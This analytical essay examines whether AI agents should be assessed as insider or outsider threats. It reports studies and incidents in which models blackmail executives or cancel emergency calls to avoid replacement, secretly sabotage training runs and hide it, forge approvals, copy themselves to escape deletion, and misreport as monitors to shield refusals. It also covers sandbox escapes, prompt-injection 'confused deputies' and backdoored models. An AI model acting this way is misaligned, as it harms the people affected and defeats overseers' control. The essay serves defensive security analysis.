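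Intentionality is harder to assess. Martin and Mercer equate a model's intent with its design or its instructions, but allow that a model may also develop intentions that come from neither. Lynch and colleagues more practically distinguish a model that fails to notice the harm from one that recognises it and proceeds, because the two need different safeguards. GPT-5.5 never mentioned fraud in its reasoning while it was helping the founder, whereas Gemini reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly". Employers have no such record of what a spy was thinking. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, so an assessor should treat it as evidence, not proof, of intent.

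Martin and Mercer suspect that AI insiders would be harder to detect than human ones. An AI system works faster, its training data has probably included every published insider case, and people find its behaviour strange. But an organisation can record every command an agent runs, which it could hardly do with an employee. This helps only if somebody compares the records with what the agent reports.

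An AI system has limited power to act on physical objects, though robots and drones are extending that power, and people or control systems can act on its output. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that armed forces already use AI to identify and rank targets in real time. The accountability part of the insider template does not apply to AI at all, because courts punish people. Martin and Mercer note that there is no agreement on who should answer for what an AI system does.

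Martin and Mercer thought the parallel with human insiders fails on timing. An organisation may unknowingly deploy a model that already has a harmful tendency, and a sound model may change after deployment, for example as well-meaning staff keep editing its instructions. But some human insiders turn hostile just before they leave, and Martin and Mercer saw "no obvious read-across" to AI. In early 2025, they argued that current models are not self-aware, so a model is unlikely to turn hostile solely because someone is about to switch it off. They also found it less plausible that an AI system could go on doing harm after its removal.

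### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*, in which Lynch and others tested this period before removal. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers tested 16 models from seven developers in a fictional company. The model could read the company's email and send its own. Its assigned mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the emails it learned that the company was adopting a global outlook, that an updated model would replace it immediately, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. They also indicated that the other decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

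The researchers counted a response as blackmail only if another model judged it to be attempted blackmail and a text search confirmed that the threat had gone to the right address. Every model blackmailed the executive at least sometimes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the charts, which give rates out of 100 runs per model.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, killing him and preventing the replacement. The researchers excluded models that cancelled the call even without a motive.

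| Model | Blackmail | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Claude Sonnet 4 cancelled the call in 22% of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Peter Salib therefore overstated the result when he wrote in Lawfare that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt murder.

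When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Telling the models not to do harm did not stop all of the misbehaviour, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*. The researchers also prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. This is evidence against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction, and it suggests that tests may understate the problem. However, the correlation doesn't show that the model's belief caused its choice, since both could have a common cause.

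The results weaken Martin and Mercer's judgement but don't refute it. Most of the published rates come from runs that combined the threat of replacement with a conflict over goals, while Martin and Mercer had written about decommissioning as the sole cause. Their premise that models are not self-aware may also be right, but it turned out not to matter much. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as AI characters in its training data would. A model can therefore resist shutdown, and send the executive the same email, without resenting anything.

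Their doubt about harm after removal also looks weaker now. In a simulated shutdown by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini copied its memory files to a public page and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to delete the backup, it deleted the visible request and made a secret copy. This is one transcript, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But in OpenAI's real incident, later agents used keys that earlier ones had left behind, so something an agent leaves in a system can do harm after the agent is gone.

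### Objections to the scenarios

Critics said the scenarios were contrived, and the researchers agreed, calling the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes them as saying that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They also suspected that putting so many important facts side by side had created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model used the affair because the story had supplied it. As of June 2025, they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

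*Good Models, Bad Choices* concluded that alignment training works under real-world conditions and that the study had found corner cases. It treated the skill needed to elicit blackmail as a sign of safety. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day the study came out, defended artificial tests.

The researchers replied that models from different developers had behaved similarly, which pointed to a general risk rather than one company's mistake. They also said that the models had not caused harm by accident but had "calculated it as the optimal path". This is a good answer to anyone who blames accident or a single vendor, but it doesn't show how often real offices will put an agent in this position. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) notes, the 96% is not a real-world rate. The study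 shows that models with ordinary office access could do what the worst human insiders do, and that a threat of replacement combined with a conflict over goals made this likely. It is not a sound source for the likelihood figure in a risk assessment.

### Results for newer models

Newer models do much better on the original test. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score, meaning it never blackmailed anyone. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers repeated the blackmail scenario and one in which the model could leak files to a competitor. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space partway through what read like a refusal.

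These scores may be misleading. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, which withheld full results because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent real situations. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had also been trained on similar scenarios, unlike later models. When Anthropic's researchers later suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, which is close to Martin and Mercer's advice to keep such tests secret.

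Lynch and colleagues simulated newer scenarios in 2026, with mixed results. They ran the sabotaged training run scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, concealed an unauthorised change once. The other ten models concealed nothing in 200 runs, although many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. In the scenario about the misleading safety result, the 13 models tested sent confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs.

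The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to interpret.

By then there was also a real case. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a volunteer software project, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Lynch and colleagues treat this as a warning about agents with broad permissions. Like the agents on the German wiki, though, this one does not fit the insider template, because it used only access open to everyone.

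### Vetting and dismissing a model

Employers vet people one at a time, but a company's AI agents often run on copies of one model, so one set of tests can cover all of them. Martin and Mercer think a lab with enough resources might evaluate a model in a day. They suggest several counterparts to a background check, such as examining the training data, reading the developer's description of the model as one would read a CV, and testing the model's honesty.

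Vetting is supposed to establish whether a person can be trusted, but testing a model shows how often it misbehaves, because identical copies behave differently from one run to the next. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to send the false notice, or warned the investors without the founder's knowledge.

Measuring how often a model misbehaves takes many runs. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, the chance that it behaves well in 20 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^20. This is about 5% when *p* is 14%, so even after 20 clean runs the model might misbehave in one task out of seven. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs. At that rate, a company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a day could still have ten incidents a day.

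Even a well-measured rate holds only for the setting where it was measured. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one scenario when its instructions gave it a name other than Claude. Companies often give their agents other names, so the developer's test results may not apply to the agent a customer runs. This supports Pistillo and colleagues' recommendation to test each model in its intended use. Updates cause a similar problem. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original model, and a vendor can change part of a system without telling its users.

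Dismissal also works differently. A company that dismisses a thieving clerk will probably get an honest replacement, but if it replaces an agent with another on the same model, the new one has the same tendencies. The company can narrow what all its agents can reach, change to another model, or wait for the developer to retrain this one. Retraining can correct every future copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff, but it can also hide the fault. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test, with careful reasoning in the examples, cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to about 3% but did not reduce it on their broader assessment. Training on advice to users with ethical dilemmas did as well on the test and also improved the broader results.

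### Deterrence and warning signs

Much of personnel security relies on employees wanting to keep their salary and career and fearing dismissal and prison. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose. Martin and Mercer accept that deterrence is mostly useful against outsiders who might want to manipulate an AI system, by persuading them that they would fail and that the organisation would expose them.

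They list one sanction for the AI insider itself, decommissioning. The 2025 experiments suggest this could backfire, since models resorted to blackmail in a situation that included their imminent replacement. Restricting an agent's permissions may have a similar effect. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini, playing a security agent, made unauthorised changes and forged a manager's approval. When it learned that it could lose its access for such changes, it deleted files. Human employees also cover their tracks to avoid sanctions, but the threat of sanctions may deter them from misconduct, and there is little evidence that it deters models. Withdrawing an agent's access without warning is therefore safer than threatening to withdraw it.

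Martin and Mercer hope that AI systems can watch one another, as colleagues do, and recommend using models from different vendors. This matters because a monitor that shares the agent's values may excuse the behaviour it is there to report, and a monitor running on the same weights is the most likely to share them. Lynch and colleagues showed models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused a task on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When told that this answer would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 85.6% of cases. When told that the wrong answer would be used that way instead, it answered wrongly in 16.7%. Under the first condition, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. The transcripts all concerned refusals that Claude models tend to approve of,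 so the other companies' models might do worse on other material.

Martin and Mercer write that practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors of insider risk in people, and that it is harder to know what to look for in an AI model. Debts, suspicious travel and heavy drinking have no equivalent there. An agent's history can resemble a human grievance. In the sabotaged training run, the agent had objected twice and lost some of its permissions, which would worry a personnel officer. But the researchers gave all 12 models much the same history, and only 12 of the 240 runs ended in concealed interference. Eleven of those 12 were Gemini's. In that scenario, an assessor would have learned much more from knowing which model the agent was running on than from reading its record of complaints.

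## Checking an AI agent against the external attacker template

If a company can't tell from an agent's record whether it will misbehave, it could decide to trust no agent, which is how organisations treat outsiders. The external attacker template assumes an adversary that starts without access and has to cross a boundary, then work through a series of stages before it can do harm. A deployed agent already has access, but security staff can still build a boundary around it and enforce it as they would against a stranger. Whether this works depends on how many of the stages the agent still has to go through, and on whether it can do its job while confined.

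### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do in computer networks. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the catalogue concerns how "external adversaries" get into networks and operate there. It groups their techniques under "tactics", which are an attacker's short-term goals. The first public version, in 2015, had nine tactics, and MITRE now lists 14. Attackers don't always go through the tactics in order, but many later steps depend on earlier ones.

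The table's second column summarises the definitions in CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page that covers all 14 tactics. The third column is inferred from the access a coding agent usually has when it works with a developer's permissions.

| Stage | What an external attacker does | What the coding agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Nothing, or reads files it is allowed to read |
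| Resource development | Obtains machines, accounts and tools | Nothing; the company supplies them |
| Initial access | Gains a foothold in the network | Nothing |
| Execution | Gets its own code to run there | Nothing; running code is part of the job |
| Persistence | Keeps its access through restarts and password changes | Nothing, unless it wants to outlast its deployment |
| Privilege escalation | Gains higher permissions | Nothing, if a developer's permissions are enough |
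| Defence evasion | Avoids detection | Only needed if the harm would look unusual |
| Credential access | Steals account names and passwords | Nothing, for passwords already on the machine |
| Discovery | Works out what the network contains | Less, because it can read the documentation |
| Lateral movement | Enters further systems | Nothing, for systems the developer uses |
| Collection | Gathers the data it wants | The same, but this can pass for work |
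| Command and control | Communicates with the machines it has taken over | Nothing; it already works there |
| Exfiltration | Takes data out | The same, if the aim is theft |
| Impact | Alters, interrupts or destroys systems and data | The same |

Each stage gives the defenders a chance to notice the adversary. If that chance were 30% at every stage, independently of the others, an intruder who has to go through five stages would go unnoticed about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), while an agent that needs only two would go unnoticed 49% of the time. Real stages aren't independent, and the chance of detection varies between them. The true gap may well be larger, because the stages left to the agent are the ones that most resemble ordinary work.

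Cases of human insiders show the same pattern. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense collected case files and labelled the insiders' actions with ATT&CK techniques, adding new techniques where none fitted. The security company CrowdStrike (2022), which contributed cases, reports that insiders routinely used privileged access they already had. They relied on simple methods available to most employees, such as email and removable drives.

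Some insiders do go through the middle stages. In a separate analysis, CrowdStrike describes insiders who exploited known software flaws to gain higher permissions, as OpenAI's agents did in the package store. An assessor should therefore watch for privilege escalation, even though an agent may not need it.

MITRE's ATT&CK matrix remains useful for an agent classified as an insider. Only 30 of its 250 entries belong to the stages up to and including initial access. (Some techniques appear under more than one tactic, so there are fewer than 250 distinct ones.) The other 220 describe what an adversary does once inside. ATT&CK began as a project to detect attackers who had already got in. A security team can look for the same behaviour in its own agents, but the defences it built for the first 30 entries won't help.

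### Shlegeris's comparison of users and staff

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, describes how companies protect themselves as a spectrum from "security from outsiders" to "security from insiders". His main examples are the users of large internet companies, as outsiders, and their engineers, as insiders.

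Companies protect themselves from users with rules that software enforces whatever the user does. Nothing a person types into a new Facebook post must let them read a stranger's private messages. A customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, can run any program on a rented machine, but no program should open another customer's private storage. These rules don't depend on staff noticing a problem and responding properly. Shlegeris sometimes calls such systems "manifestly safe". The approach is practical because users need only a few kinds of access. Companies also have little choice, because they have far too many users for people to supervise.

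Engineers need much more detailed access than users do. An engineer might be able to log in to machines that hold users' data, and could also hide something harmful in the company's code. Companies therefore rely on other people to check engineers' work. Several engineers may have to approve a sensitive command, and a colleague reads new code before it runs anywhere near private data. This takes a lot of labour, but there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also have less opportunity to probe the safeguards by trial and error, since a company that catches one can dismiss him or have him arrested.

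Shlegeris says that real companies mix the two approaches. Their staff investigate odd events in case an outside hacker has got past the automatic rules. Companies also often give engineers a set of prepared actions known to be safe, instead of letting them run any command on live machines. The difference between the two cases is which approach companies rely on more.

He draws two conclusions about AI systems that work inside the companies that build them. The first is that the companies' security staff are preparing for the wrong threat. When he talked with them, they often seemed to picture AIs working as engineers and researchers as outsiders, who would work through small, locked-down infrastructure. He guesses that these AIs will need access as wide as human staff have, and that fixed rules can't secure access that wide. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of private conversations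 and a guess about the future, and he says he isn't sure the AIs will need that much access.

OpenAI's sandboxes, which allowed only one route out, to the package store, resembled the arrangement he describes. This lends some support to his account of how security staff think. But a test agent needs far less access than an AI employee would, so the agents' escape shows only that one restricted setup wasn't secure enough.

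He also concludes that AI combines the hard parts of both problems. Like staff, AI workers need broad and detailed access, and like users, they outnumber the people who guard against them.

| | Users | Engineers | AI agents doing engineers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Very large | Small enough for colleagues to check | Can exceed the number of staff |
| Access | Narrow | Broad and detailed | Broad and detailed |
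| Main protection | Automatic rules | Review by people | Unsettled |
| Chances to probe the safeguards | Many | Few | Probably many, since dismissal deters them little |

### How many agents there are

The claim about numbers was a forecast in 2025, and Anthropic has since published figures that support it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is almost certainly more than the company has employees.

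The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 every second. A reviewer who judged one decision every ten seconds for eight hours a day would get through 2,880 a day. Anthropic would need more than 11,000 such reviewers working seven days a week to review every decision.

Anthropic uses automated monitoring. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in one month. A second system reads the records afterwards. Mint reports that it flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that people see about 50 of the most serious cases, or about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

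Neither of Shlegeris's two approaches quite describes a monitor that decides whether an action looks harmful. The rule that keeps one AWS customer out of another's storage gives the same answer every time, without anyone judging the customer's intent. The monitor can be wrong, as a colleague can, but it works much faster.

Agents on the same model tend to share its faults, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic faces 30,000 adversaries. Almost all of the agents might be harmless, or almost all might misbehave in the same circumstances. Even one harmful decision in 100 million would mean about ten a month. The low rate of blocked actions includes only what the monitor caught, so some of the other actions may have been harmful.

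Review by colleagues is the main protection against malicious human engineers, but The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could review less, wait longer, or let AI models do more of the reviewing. Shlegeris doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because defenders have advantages too. His organisation therefore studies AI control, meaning ways to get useful work safely out of models that might be trying to do harm.

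### The case for treating agents as outsiders

Several readers who replied to Shlegeris's post disputed the premise that AI workers need insider access. One pointed out that companies give people broad, standing permissions partly to keep them content. An employee would resign if they had to repeat one step 1,000 times and request permission under a new reference number each time, but an agent can do this with little delay. It could request access to a few database fields for one task and lose it when the task ended, and a different agent could do the next step. It also doesn't need to see the whole business to understand its part, because it can read the relevant documents in moments.

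Another reader guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from AI with no more than 20% of the access. The agent could say when it thought more access would help, and a person could decide whether to grant it. Nobody has measured these percentages, but limiting access is ordinary security practice, and most employees can't open the accounts department's records.

A reader who had worked in company IT suggested separating the machines that run the model from the tools it uses. The model's calculations take place on specialised chips, but the commands it issues can run elsewhere. Running on a machine gives a model no special rights over it. If a security team keeps the two groups apart, any sign that an agent has affected the machines that run it is suspicious, just as it would be if an outside user had done it. Large companies already apply this idea to people. The administrators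 who run most of the systems may have no access to the logs of their own actions or to the system that grants permissions.

This argument is convincing for most companies, because an agent that handles invoices has no reason to use the machines that run its model. It is harder to apply at an AI company, where engineering work includes improving the software that trains and runs models. That work would require some agents to cross the line and use the machines that run their models, which also hold the weights.

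The established security principle of "assume breach", which means planning as though an attacker were already inside, supports the same side. According to Strom and colleagues, MITRE's researchers worked on that basis when they began testing ways to detect intruders on part of their own company network, in an environment set up in 2010. One person who replied to Shlegeris applied the principle to AI, arguing that because nobody can see why a model does what it does, it is safest to suppose that it has been compromised. This avoids having to settle whether the agent deserves trust, but it also makes the two templates more alike, because a company that assumes a breach is defending against someone who already has working access.

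### The badly built sandbox

Some security specialists think an escaped agent shows only that somebody built its sandbox badly. After OpenAI's incident report, Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that connecting the agents to the package store's proxy (a server that fetches and keeps copies of software) was "entirely unnecessary". In his design, sandboxed agents would request a package from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put it where the sandboxed agents could read it but not change it.

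He is probably right about the route. If the agents had been unable to change the store, they could not have left messages for one another in it, and they would have had one less system to take over. On OpenAI's side, the incident in June and July was a containment failure. That explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them used the opening once it existed. Most malicious programs that analysts run in sandboxes look for openings only if somebody wrote them to, whereas OpenAI's agents did so while trying to pass a test.

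A better sandbox would also be hard to run at this scale, because people could hardly have answered every request for a package. If other agents answered them, those agents would have access to both sides of the boundary, and the company would need to trust them as insiders. There were also signs of trouble beyond the sandbox. The Stack quotes the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". If that is correct, some people already saw the training as part of the problem.

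*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a different criticism from Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois, who thinks OpenAI mistakenly relied on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test, with little context. He wants a reassessment each time the agent acquires a new capability, much like the rule for reopening a classification. His criticism counts against fixed rules but not against narrow access, since granting permissions for each task would give a company natural points at which to reassess.

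### The pressure to widen access

Narrow access slows work down, because an employee has to do any part the agent lacks permission for, and people are slower than agents. In one of the replies to Shlegeris, the writer considered how a company might avoid this by dividing the work among several agents. One would write and test code in an isolated environment, others would review the code, and still others would guard sensitive data and release it only for good reasons. The writer expected companies to prefer a single agent that does the whole job, because it would probably work better and would certainly be cheaper and easier to build.

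Other readers answered that companies resist the same temptation with people. A development team could release new features faster if every member had full control of the live servers and the customer database, but most software companies don't allow it. The answer is fair, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because separating duties relies partly on different people wanting different things. One reader remarked that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to rob their employer, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Agents running on the same model may be closer to sharing a brain. Dividing permissions among them should still limit accidents, and it makes any harm require more steps, but it gives weaker protection against a fault they all share.

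Because a company can't dismiss one faulty copy of an AI and keep the rest, as it could with employees, one reader expected companies to move towards specialised agents with limited roles. That seems plausible mainly after a costly incident.

So far the pressure seems to be towards using agents more widely. In a survey by Anthropic, which sells agents, 57% of organisations said they used them for work with several stages, including 16% whose agents worked across several teams. For 2026, 29% planned to use agents in cross-team projects. An agent that works across teams needs at least some access to each team's systems.

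Speed gives AI companies another reason to keep access wide. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gain depends on broad access, and a company that believes its rivals are moving just as fast is unlikely to restrict access to find out.

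There is also some evidence that agents do not currently need an employee's full access. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which none of six leading models met the institute's standard for employees on its own work tasks. While models fall short of that standard, an employee usually has to direct and check the work, and can carry out the sensitive steps himself. It is uncertain how long this will last, and it may already be changing at Anthropic, which says Claude leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision.

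Many companies would find narrow access difficult even if they wanted it. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv says that many organisations have no reliable inventory of where agents are operating, which identities they use and what data they can reach. Fred Rica of the consultancy BDO says that many still have no central means of controlling agents. Both sell help with the problem, which gives them a reason to stress it. But a company can't set an agent's permissions task by task if it doesn't know the agent exists.

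### Harm through permitted work

Even a perfect boundary wouldn't prevent all harm. Suppose a company's coding agent can only propose changes to the code of the payment system, and can't read the payroll, reach the internet or touch the live servers. One of its changes contains a subtle flaw that lets a customer's payment go through twice. The agent crossed no boundary, and no access rule could have stopped it, because writing that code was its job.

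In its definition of impact, CISA notes that business processes "can look fine" after an adversary has altered them. Shlegeris gives harmful code as one of two ways an engineer could abuse his position, and fixed rules handle it worse than the other. A rule can specify which files an agent may change, but someone or something has to judge whether the change is good. Rules are similarly limited for an agent that summarises reports for an official, because it can leave out the important one without any access beyond the reports themselves.

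Narrow access still limits the damage. The agent confined to the payment system can't also corrupt the backups, and a reviewer has fewer changes to examine. One reader told Shlegeris that with coding tools in 2025, an employee typically assigns the task, checks the code and submits it under his own name, and a colleague reviews it as usual. Somebody is then responsible for each change, but the employee may be checking much more code than he used to, and may come to approve it without much thought.

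An assessor can use the external attacker template for systems that an agent has no reason to touch, such as the logs, the system that grants permissions and, in most companies, the machines that hold the model. Static rules work for these systems. The insider template is right for the agent's own output, however tightly the company has confined the agent, because the company has to rely on that output to benefit from it.

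### Telling an intruder from an agent in the logs

So far the assessor has known which agent he is dealing with, but a security team that receives an alert may know only that an account is reading files it has never opened before. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of AttackIQ, which sells security testing, said that an external attacker working through an AI agent might behave much like an organisation's own agent pushing against its limits. His colleague Paul Reid described the "overwhelming speed and force" of agents compared with people. Speed might once have suggested an automated attack, but it is now just as consistent with a company's own agents.

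Strom and colleagues warn against inferring too much from a single action. Using a valid account is normal in any organisation and rarely justifies an alert without further context. A command that displays a computer's network settings appears in ATT&CK because intruders have used it, but technicians use it all the time. They also advise against identifying the group behind an attack solely by its techniques, because many groups use the same ones. The same caution applies to deciding whether an adversary is an insider or an outsider.

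Baker recommends looking at what happened before and after the suspicious access. An intruder usually has to get in first, and may then raise his permissions or move from another system. An agent can often skip these stages, and its session should begin with a task that somebody assigned. The method is weakest when an intruder has logged in with a stolen password, because there may be almost nothing to see before the login.

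He would also ask whether the account is doing things that make no sense for its role. This works well when the role is narrow. If an agent's only task is to match invoices to orders, an attempt to open the source code is plainly wrong, and Brian Golumbeck of Optiv would have the company stop the agent or refer the decision to someone. If the agent has a developer's access to everything, very little counts as unusual. Narrow permissions therefore help with detection as well as prevention, so they are worth adopting even for an agent that a company regards as an insider.

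When behaviour doesn't settle the question, records of origin often can. The team needs to know who the company issued the credential to, which machine the session is running on, and what task, if any, it belongs to. A session that matches a current task but goes beyond it is the company's own agent exceeding its limits. If an agent's credential turns up on a machine the company doesn't recognise, somebody has probably stolen it. If no record matches at all, the team should assume an external attacker until it learns otherwise. These checks take minutes if the company keeps an inventory of its agents, but may take days if it doesn't.

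The immediate response is much the same in each case, with the team revoking the credential and stopping the session. If the culprit is an intruder, the team then needs to find how they got in and any other foothold they have. If it is the company's own agent, the priority is every other run with the same model and permissions, because those runs will keep working while the team searches for a break-in. A matching record also doesn't prove the agent acted on its own initiative, because an outsider may have put instructions in a document the agent read as part of its task.

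## Handling cases that fit both templates

When the credential, machine and task in the logs all match the company's records, the security team knows that the agent belongs to the company, but not whether it went wrong by itself or an outsider manipulated it. The two templates don't help much here, because each combines an assumption about access with an assumption about motive. An AI agent can have access that the organisation granted and a harmful goal that came from someone else or that nobody chose.

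### Access and the source of the goal

An assessor can settle the access question as before, by listing what each owner has granted the agent. The source of the agent's goal is a separate question with four common answers. The goal may have arisen from training or from the task itself, without anybody choosing it. The person instructing the agent may want the harm. Somebody may have tampered with the model before the organisation deployed it. Or an outsider may have redirected the agent while it was working.

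| Source of the harmful goal | The owner gave the agent access | The owner gave it no access |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose it | Gemini secretly disables its team's training run (simulation) | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| The person instructing the agent | GPT-5.5 helps a founder hide a payment from investors (simulation) | Spies run a campaign through an AI system |
| Someone who tampered with the model before deployment | A bank's agent approves loans for a criminal group | The same agent attacks another bank |
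| An outsider, while the agent is working | A hospital's agent obeys instructions in a referral letter and sends out patient records | The same agent, obeying the letter, tries to enter a laboratory's systems |

The bank and the hospital are invented examples, but the espionage campaign is a real case that Anthropic disclosed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls it the first espionage campaign orchestrated by an AI system.

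Some real cases don't fit neatly into one column. In August 2026 ABC News reported that a person's AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved either step. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, treated the incident as an example of goal misalignment. The gym may well have given the user an account, but an ordinary customer's account doesn't authorize changes to other people's places on a waiting list. For that act, the assistant belongs with the agents that had no access, and nobody chose the goal.

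Classifying the threat helps a company decide what to repair. If a letter compromised the hospital's agent, the hospital has to find every agent that read the letter. If the fault is in the model, every agent running on it is suspect, including those that never open letters. Some people in the security business think such distinctions matter less than they used to. A sponsored post on the site of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, describes the difference between internal and external threats as "increasingly meaningless". Ryan McCurdy of Liquibase, which sells tools for controlling changes to databases, told Global Security Mag that a compromised agent and a well-behaved one should face the same controls before their actions reach live systems. McCurdy is right about those controls, because a wrong payment costs the same whatever caused it.

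### Subverted agents

A subverted agent has legitimate access and follows instructions that an outsider has slipped into what it reads. The hospital authorized its agent to open patient records, and the letter's writer supplied the goal. Computer engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, mentions confused deputies among the dangers of poorly governed AI agents (Alger, 2026, *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates*).

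The nearest human equivalent is an employee who opens a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, written for nuclear facilities, calls such a person an "unwitting insider", someone without harmful intent whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge. CISA also classifies such an employee as an insider threat, of the accidental type.

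The comparison understates what an agent can do. The employee who opens the link lets the intruder in, but the intruder still has to find the records and take them out. A subverted agent can do all of that itself. Like the careless employee, it doesn't intend to betray the hospital, but it is as useful to the outsider as a bribed employee.

Stolen credentials are a different case, although security firms often put them under the same heading. Haber divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, where a compromised insider is someone whose password or device an attacker has taken over. Under the access test, the thief is an external attacker, and checking where the session came from will probably expose the theft. A subverted agent passes that check because its machine, password and task are all genuine, so the team has to look at what the agent read.

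An agent may have read the text that changed its behaviour long before the change appears. Chu describes a document that an agent finds in a routine web search and that corrupts its long-term memory, so that it behaves differently in an unrelated session weeks later. Chu presents this as one of three production incidents, but describes only what can happen and gives no date or victim. An organisation whose agents keep memories would therefore need to keep records of what the agents read for at least as long as it keeps the memories.

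The possibility of subversion also limits what ordinary testing can show. Suppose the hospital's agent obeys a stranger's instructions in only one letter out of 10,000. That would be a small risk if the letters were random, but an outsider who can find out what such a letter looks like will send that one, on a day he chooses. The hospital can use the rate from ordinary testing to estimate how often accidents will happen, but to learn how hard the agent is to subvert, it has to have people try.

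### Planted agents

A planted agent was harmful before the organisation deployed it, because somebody poisoned its training data or compromised a supplier. Nuclear planners have long considered the human version. According to the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, an adversary may take a job at a plant to exploit the access later, and staff may turn hostile after they join. Private companies also have this problem, and a post on ISACA's site describes applicants for remote jobs who use invented CVs and deepfakes in interviews to obtain access.

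A spy hired this way has only one employee's access, whereas a planted model could put the same hidden fault into every agent the bank runs.

Vetting may also miss the fault in a planted model, because the model can behave well until it meets a particular trigger. Even 3,000 clean runs wouldn't expose the fault if none of them included the trigger. The assessor therefore has to rely more on where the model and its training data came from, much as an employer checks references because an interview can't reveal everything.

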